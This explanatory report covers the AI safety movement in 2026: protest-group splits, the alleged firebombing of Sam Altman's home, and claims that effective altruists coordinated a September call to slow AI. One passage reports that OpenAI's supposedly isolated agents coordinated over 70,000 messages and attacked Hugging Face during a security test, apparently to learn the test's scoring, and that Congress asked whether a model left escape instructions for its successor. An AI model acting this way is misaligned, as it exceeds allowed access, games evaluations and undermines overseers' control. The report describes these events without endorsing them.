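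Stop AI split from this movement in 2024. Elmore says she expelled its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to break the law as civil disobedience. Reichstadter later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

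Stop AI alerted the security teams of the big AI companies, according to a statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, an EA Forum post. The group says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

The protests are small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, even though the city has a long history of protest and growing hostility to AI companies. One demand was that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does too. The article argues that hedging the demand this way limits how many people it can rally.

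### Long arguments and short slogans

That demand would have done better on LessWrong, where writers have room to explain why a pause by one company might achieve little. Readers there expect definitions, probabilities and replies to objections. On X or a placard, the condition takes up space and weakens the message. Elmore has held a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", which is easy to remember but doesn't reflect the views of the many community members who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

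In a long post, an author can hide a doubtful premise among thousands of words, and few outsiders will read far enough to find it. A short, specific claim is easier to check. A claim that a particular system rejected particular applicants can be a better contribution than a long essay about superintelligence, though a short post has little room to show that the same thing happens to thousands of others.

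Podcasts and videos also have room for long arguments, but listeners may trust a speaker they like without checking the reasoning. These formats also reach people who don't read forums. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people making videos and other content about AI safety, told Transformer that most of the public's reaction to the field is "Who are you guys?"

Messages also lose detail as people repeat them. Suppose a warning comes with three qualifications, about how likely the disaster is, when it might happen and what could prevent it. If each qualification has an 80% chance of surviving each retelling, all three survive one retelling about half the time (0.8³ = 51%) and three retellings only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The final audience may hear that extinction is certain and close, even if nobody lied.

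New audiences also connect warnings about AI to their own grievances. Safety advocates have long worried that talking about jobs or surveillance would draw attention away from extinction. Alex McCoy, who works on the left-wing side of Humans First, thinks these subjects can instead bring people into the movement, and told Transformer that people's concern about them "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. A broader movement would be harder to ignore, but its founders would have less control over what its members wanted or did.

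### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the man was carrying kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. The document listed names and addresses, and in it he admitted trying to kill Altman.

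Moreno-Gama faces federal explosives and firearms charges, and in May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), and in July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. A judge then set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, ABC7 San Francisco reports in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Police also searched for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

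The suspect gave an interview before the attack. A producer of the podcast *The Last Invention*, writing in Longview Investigations, says his team found Moreno-Gama on Stop AI's Discord server, where he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When a reporter asked what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024.

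In the January interview, Moreno-Gama said that arguments by Yudkowsky, Leahy and the physicist Max Tegmark had drawn him in, and that the other side seldom had good answers. He had been a fan of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and of Bernie Sanders before he found Yudkowsky through videos. He declined to comment on whether people should stop extinction by any means necessary. When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said one person would not make much of a dent.

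He had also joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier, and in December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI counted 34 messages from him. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

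PauseAI says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a hostile account, says he held six "community roles". Both statements could be true, because a Discord role is a tag attached to a user, and some servers let users choose their own.

Stop AI says that he asked whether talk of violence would get him banned, that it answered with a firm yes, and that he then stopped posting there. The rule kept violent talk off the server, but it also meant nobody there saw what he wrote next. PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful groups make violence less likely because the alternative is desperate people acting alone. This is plausible, but his case neither confirms nor refutes it, since he had access to two such groups and took little part in either.

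### Did the community's arguments cause the attack?

Garry's List calls the violence "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made a more careful version of the charge, telling Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if it never calls for violence. Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). He also said fear of AI was justified and asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

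The suspect's own account is good evidence that the community's arguments shaped his beliefs, and those arguments probably affected his alleged choice of target. The account is much weaker evidence that they made him violent. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, then without the belief that the world was about to end, he might have attacked someone else for another reason or he might have been harmless, and one case is not enough to tell which.

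Testing whether the community's arguments lead to attacks requires comparing people who have encountered them with similar people who have not. Almost none of the many people who have heard that AI may cause extinction have attacked anyone, but the arguments could still raise a tiny risk many times over and leave it tiny. One attack is too few to estimate the risk even among people who have heard the arguments. If attacks happen at random and one occurs in a given period, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per period. Counting the alleged threat against OpenAI's staff in November 2025 as a second event would change the range to about 0.24 to 7.2, which is still very wide, and would not provide a comparison group.

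Public reactions to the attack also show no simple link between fear of extinction and support for violence. Yudkowsky, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned it. The jokes and applause that Transformer found were on Reddit and Instagram, from people outside the AI safety world, and it compared them to the praise for Mangione. A reporter noticed these comments rather than conducting a survey, but they suggest that anger at rich executives can make violence attractive even without beliefs about superintelligence.

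Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame such attacks on the mere existence of protest groups. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, and gives the Luddites as an example. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing threats against AI executives over several years with threats against executives in industries not accused of risking human extinction, such as health insurance. They would also have to account for the executives' fame, since Altman was in the news long before most people had heard of p(doom).

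## Was the 2026 call to slow AI development the work of a coordinated network?

In September 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies agreed, within days of one another, that the industry should slow down. Critics of effective altruism (EA) believe its members spent the summer arranging this. Some of the people involved did plan publicity together, but there is much less evidence that anyone secretly directed the whole sequence.

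### From the July breach to Amodei's essay

According to OpenAI's incident report, its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for other developers, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a security test, and said so publicly the next day.

Congress responded quickly. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, filed it with him, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article. The bill would let the homeland security secretary order companies to slow down, suspend or shut off AI products. The same day, Jay Obernolte, another Republican, introduced an amended version of a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

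On 28 July about 1,300 employees of American frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to slow the automation of AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter "organizational support", according to a statement quoted in The Stanford Review.

In August House Democrats sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, published reports on the attack. METR's report described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack,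 apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him at 7:46 pm Eastern time, and his thread on X followed at 8:04. At 9:27, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon's warning was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon the next morning in support of a bill he and Representative Greg Casar had announced five days before the resignation.

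Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and international cooperation, with regulation to bind any developer that refused to join. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours.

### How Washington reacted

David Sacks had been making his accusation for more than a year by then. In May 2025 he said on the *All-In* podcast that Anthropic was exaggerating legitimate concerns to win headlines and that "there is an agenda here", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning getting a government to write rules that protect established firms. In November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex"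 funded by EA billionaires, according to Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Fortune, 2025). Sacks left his post as White House AI and crypto czar in March 2026 but kept making this argument on the podcast.

After Coxon's resignation, other people in and around the administration joined in criticizing effective altruism. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reports that Sankar, an ally of Trump, called effective altruism a "doomsday cult" that had taken over the minds of AI researchers. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of the president saluting. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) says that Axios reported in late September on a White House memo that called the movement catastrophist, globalist and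 sectarian. Khaleej Times reports that the memo also accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

By early December, no official inquiry into the EA network was publicly known. Official investigators have looked at the companies instead. The Federal Trade Commission is examining OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers, and on 30 September METR's Chris Painter testified to the Senate about the agents' break-ins. Shapira discusses both events in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

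The political argument had meanwhile moved on to legislation. Democrats won the midterm elections in November and plan a series of AI bills for January, including a proposal for independent experts to test leading models. Two senior Republican senators, John Thune and Ted Cruz, were already negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a law that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Sacks predicts that such powers will lead to a "surveillance and censorship state".

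### The case that it was coordinated

The accusers' best evidence concerns the first half hour after Coxon posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, so strangers were unlikely to find his thread. Yet three professional advocates reposted it within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person to quote it worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a conservative column by Alexander Muse, concludes that the message reached the public through an existing advocacy network.

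The same donors support much of that network. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021 and included Dustin Moskovitz. Muse points out that Tallinn was an early investor in the company Coxon left and also funded groups that publicised the departure.

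The Stanford Review extends the argument to the rest of the summer. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy. Encode's funders include Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the METR and Redwood investigation, had worked at Coefficient Giving. Hjalmar Wijk, another co-author, had worked at Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. People with ties to EA had therefore helped to organise the employees' letter, investigated the attack and promoted Coxon's resignation.

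The Substack writer DataRepublican offers a motive, claiming that effective altruists multiply the badness of extinction by its probability, so they need only show that the probability is above zero to justify almost anything. But with eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, fewer than many ordinary health programmes are meant to prevent. The argument works as DataRepublican describes only if one also counts enormous numbers of future people. Coxon and Hubinger did not rely on tiny probabilities anyway; Hubinger's estimate was above 10%.

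Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build artificial general intelligence, makes a less hostile version of the claim. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but describes the resignation as part of a well-organised media strategy by a group Coxon had belonged to for years. This is easier to defend than the idea that the participants were pretending, since sincere people often run media campaigns.

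### Which of the facts hold up?

The timing is the best-supported part of the accusation. Muse and The Stanford Review both report that the Journal's article appeared 18 minutes before the thread. The article included an interview about the resignation, so the Journal must have known about it before the thread appeared. Coxon also had real links to the community. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent several years among London's rationalists. He says he relates to them but opposes some of their practices, such as veganism.

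Other details are wrong or lack support. The Stanford Review says that Tallinn founded and currently leads the Future of Life Institute. He was one of several founders, and Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, which is just as hostile to the institute, names the physicist Max Tegmark as its president. The mistake makes two of Encode's funders look like one man's project.

The Stanford Review also ties Steven Adler, another of Guidelight's leaders, to EA because he previously worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. It calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist" but gives no evidence for that. Crawford is known for promoting "progress studies", which looks at how technology and economic growth have improved human life. Progress studies and EA share some readers and donors, but a job at Crawford's institute is poor evidence of a tie to EA.

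Muse's list of grants has a similar gap. It includes $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford, who reposted the thread, worked for the AI Policy Network. The two organisations may be connected, though Muse does not say how. All the 2025 grants also came well before the resignation. They helped fund organisations that could react quickly, but nothing suggests they funded this reaction.

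The Stanford Review's account of the attack also leaves out facts that weaken its argument. It dates the disclosure to 21 July, although Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days earlier. It calls the METR and Redwood report the first independent investigation, which may be right, but does not mention that OpenAI published its own report the same day.

Sacks went further than most and suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Coxon had received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a Good Ventures programme in 2022 and stayed at Anthropic for only four months. But he had worked at OpenAI since 2023, mostly on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. A friend tried to talk him out of this work because it could be dangerous, but he carried on. A former colleague, Will DePue, remembered him as a "normal researcher". This doesn't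 rule out a plan, but it would have been odd for a committed campaigner to prepare by spending years helping to make models more capable.

### How much can shared ties prove?

The value of this long list of connections as evidence of coordination depends on how common such connections are among people who work on AI risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people in the field have some tie to the EA network. If five of them act independently, the chance that all five have ties is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the network had chosen all five, that chance would be at most 1. Finding that all five have ties therefore favours coordination by a factor of at most 1/0.59, or about 1.7.

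Bayes' theorem shows how much this should change someone's mind. Someone who initially thought a hidden plan was 10% likely gave it odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.7 gives 1.7 to 9, or a probability of about 16%. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of the field with ties | Chance that five independent people all have ties | Greatest support for coordination | A 10% suspicion rises to at most |
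|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.77 | 1.3 times | 13% |
| 90% | 0.59 | 1.7 times | 16% |
| 70% | 0.17 | 6 times | 40% |
| 50% | 0.03 | 32 times | 78% |

The same five people's ties could therefore be almost worthless as evidence or quite persuasive. Nobody knows the true share, and it depends on what counts as a tie. It must be high under The Stanford Review's definition, which includes old forum accounts and former employers. A stricter definition would make each tie more informative, but fewer people on the list would have one. Accusers who count ties under the loose definition can't treat them as if they were as rare as ties under the strict one.

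Two further problems make the list weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The five people are unlikely to be independent even if nobody directs them, because friends hire friends and recommend one another to reporters. If all five came from one circle, and 90% of such circles had ties to EA, the factor would fall from 1.7 to 1.1. The accuser also chooses whom to investigate. If only a tenth of the 1,300 people who signed the letter had ties to EA, the accuser would still have 130 names to choose from, so a list of five would prove nothing.

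Roytburg describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks cited, has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors. She concludes that the movement is "top down". Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, told Fortune that it is "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggest. A shared funder is consistent with both descriptions, because a funder can support many organisations without telling each one what to announce and when, as government science agencies do with hundreds of laboratories.

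People's actions in the first half hour are better evidence than a list of their ties. Three advocates would very rarely notice an account with no followers within 15 minutes by chance. They could have read the Journal's article and gone looking for the thread, but more likely at least one of them knew it was coming.

### Press planning, campaigning and secret direction

Coxon's account explains how they might have known. He told Hindustan Times that the decision to leave the industry was his own. He then asked friends and people working on AI safety for advice, and they soon helped spread his warning. According to Amuse on X, he also told the Fox News presenter Bret Baier that he had worked with no one. The two statements are consistent if he meant the decision to resign, but not if he meant the publicity.

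Coxon may also have had professional help. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a column hostile to Anthropic, says later reporting revealed that a communications firm called DEY was seeking interviews for him. If that is right, it matters who hired the firm and when. If the client approached Coxon before he had decided to quit, that would support Sacks's suspicion. If Coxon or a friend hired DEY afterwards, the firm was doing the routine work such firms do for authors, companies and politicians.

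The 18-minute gap is evidence of this ordinary kind of planning. Reporters often prepare a story in advance and agree when to publish it. The Journal would have had its article ready whether Coxon had arranged the interview alone, with friends or on instructions from a donor, so we can't tell from the gap which of these happened. Muse thinks the Journal published a few minutes too early.

Much of the other activity that summer was open campaigning. The employees' letter made a public demand and named its supporters. The Future of Life Institute publicly offers grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for religious projects on AI, and anyone can apply. Dossier treats these grants as an attempt to buy access to churches. The programme is public, though a congregation may well want to know who paid for a speaker or a course.

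The student campaign Irreplaceable has been less open. It launched on 28 August and offered organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Its website names no donors, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety and had helped organise Humans First. The day before the launch, the founder of a fellowship told the effective altruism community that Irreplaceable had come out of the Center. Students could not learn this from the campaign's website.

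Irreplaceable is good evidence that people in this network plan protests together and sometimes disclose too little about it. It launched 11 days before Coxon resigned, so it can't have been a response to his resignation. No known evidence links it to his decision, the Journal's interview or Amodei's essay. An organisation can prepare for October because it expects AI to be in the news, without knowing what the news will be.

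Secret direction would mean that someone assigned these roles and hid it. Muse, who argues for coordination as strongly as anyone, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. He says that Coxon's scholarship and fellowship "fit either story", and suggests that the matter could be settled by the messages that put the Journal's reporter in touch with Coxon and by the three advocates' calendars. Sacks was ready to ask Coxon about this on his podcast, but Coxon cancelled that morning. Coxon may have had something to hide, but having just spent several days as the most discussed person in the AI industry could also explain the cancellation.

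### Events that no network arranged

Any theory that EA organised the whole episode has to explain why companies with no reason to help EA took part. Hugging Face made the attack public, though its business depends on openly released models and many safety advocates want rules that would restrict them. OpenAI then admitted that its own agents were responsible, while its president was funding a campaign against candidates who wanted to regulate AI. It may have done so because investigators would have found out anyway, a reason that has nothing to do with EA.

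The Trump administration had become more cautious before the attack. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models because they had become so good at finding security flaws. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes a 2 June executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum issued four days later. Both still aimed to speed up the adoption of AI, so they were not calls for a slowdown. But they show that officials who disliked talk of doom could come to fear the models after seeing what they could do. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasts this change with Vice-President JD Vance's earlier warning against "hand-wringing about safety".

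On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it had to block everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning. Sacks defended the administration the next day. The administration had hoped to discredit fear of AI, but it restricted the models on national security grounds, and Anthropic, which supposedly benefits from such fear, lost sales.

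The people who called for a slowdown were also more varied than the accusation implies. The Stanford Review documents the EA ties of the letter's organisers but not of its 1,300 signatories. Lieu's co-sponsor was a Republican. Two directors with EA ties had taken part in the 2023 vote that removed Altman from his job for five days, and Musk was suing Altman's company. Both men could have had selfish reasons to endorse Amodei's essay, since a joint slowdown would not weaken either one's competitive position and a public promise requires very little. If so, they were acting in their own interest, not on orders from a charity movement.

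The Stanford Review notes that Anthropic was the largest contributor to Obernolte's campaign committee in 2025–26 and the second-largest to Lieu's. These contributions are a better reason for suspicion than a forum account, because politicians want to keep donors happy. But politicians also keep proposals ready for when the news makes them popular. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one, and Sanders and Casar had announced theirs before Coxon resigned. Muse says even Sacks does not think Sanders planned any of this.

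### Could one resignation have set off the rest?

Many people can make similar statements at around the same time without a plan if they already hold an opinion but are afraid to express it. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the events of September a "preference cascade". Suppose ten colleagues all privately want to slow AI down, but differ in how many others must speak before they will. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on. Once the first speaks, the other nine soon follow. Had the first been unwilling to go first, all ten would have stayed silent, even with the same opinions about AI. An outsider who sees ten people speak in one week may reasonably suspect that they arranged it.

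In a preference cascade, people reveal a belief they already had, whereas in an information cascade they copy one from others. Coxon's account of his own part fits a preference cascade, since he said he was only voicing in public what AI researchers discuss in private. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the thread. Later a Google engineer, Robert O'Callahan, resigned from a team designing faster and cheaper AI chips because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

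Politicians seem to have changed in a similar way. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After the resignation, he went to meet one representative and ended up answering questions from about six who came through the room. In a poll that Mowshowitz quotes, the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues.

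Mowshowitz belongs to the community and would naturally prefer this explanation. A cascade and a plan are also compatible, because a group that knew how many people were keeping quiet could look for someone to speak first. But such a group could only start the process. Nobody would have followed without already holding these opinions privately, and the group could not have decided what each person then said. *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, in the newsletter Obsolete, makes a related point about Coxon's audience, arguing that if an artificial campaign could win more than 100 million views on X in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. The comparison is not quite fair, since frightening news spreads more easily than reassuring news, but the industry's money has not bought it a similar audience.

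Sacks instead attributes the size of the audience to donors who had spent years frightening Americans. As evidence, he cites a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways, including press freedom and economic growth, for this to show what the donors' money did. Other democracies that received less of the money are a better comparison. In the Politico poll of September 2026, similar majorities in all six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If American donations were the main cause of American fear, we would expect a larger gap between the United States and the other countries.

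### Would a slowdown have made Anthropic richer?

Sacks and Muse combine two theories that are hard to reconcile. In one, believers in EA want to stop AI because they think it will kill everyone. In the other, Anthropic wants rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. A believer might welcome a halt even if it ruined Anthropic, but a company seeking protection from competition would want to keep selling its models. Someone who switches between the theories can explain almost anything Anthropic does.

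The theory about profit has some support. Amodei's essay discusses a government waiver of competition law that would let companies agree on a common pace, and asks for rules to bind those that would not join. Amuse on X also points out that once a developer has released an open model, nobody can recall it or monitor how people use it. A rule that approved only models a company could withdraw would therefore exclude every open model. Amodei says he opposes a blanket ban, but the rule would have much the same effect. This is a sound objection to such a rule, and it does not depend on EA's involvement.

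Other evidence fits the profit theory less well. Mowshowitz says that the labs, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from talking publicly about extinction, which would be strange if such talk were marketing. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from rules that kept out new competitors but would probably suffer from the slowdown he called for.

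Coxon also did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct that would have given regulators a case. He told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, but that he had not seen Anthropic do so. Critics are right that he was predicting a problem rather than revealing a secret, and that some of the press treated his statement as more than a prediction. He rejects the word "whistleblower".

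### What the accused say

EA's representatives mostly answer that the movement has no centre from which anyone could direct it. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not run it. He told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that EA could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that EA has no leader or spokesperson, even if this means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

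The lack of a leader is evidence against central control of thousands of people, but it doesn't rule out a plan among a few. A dozen advocates who know one another could organise a media campaign without asking Robinson. Large donors can also have considerable power in a movement without a president.

Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, replied to Sacks in November 2025 that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted AI's benefits. Adelstein answered more directly that the fact that wealthy people agree a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", and that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that billionaires discuss.

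Peter Singer at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. In his reply, he asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can object to effectiveness. He points out that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell estimates this money will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a strong answer to the memo's line about shrimp and families, but it doesn't help establish whether anyone coordinated the events of September, since a movement that saves children from malaria could also run a media campaign about AI.

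Singer starts with OpenAI's disclosure in July, followed by Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and traces the underlying fear back to Alan Turing in the 1950s. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom AFP met at an EA conference in New York in October, gave the movement more credit. He at first found its interest in AI "a little bit off-putting", but now thinks that without its pioneers nobody would take the danger very seriously.
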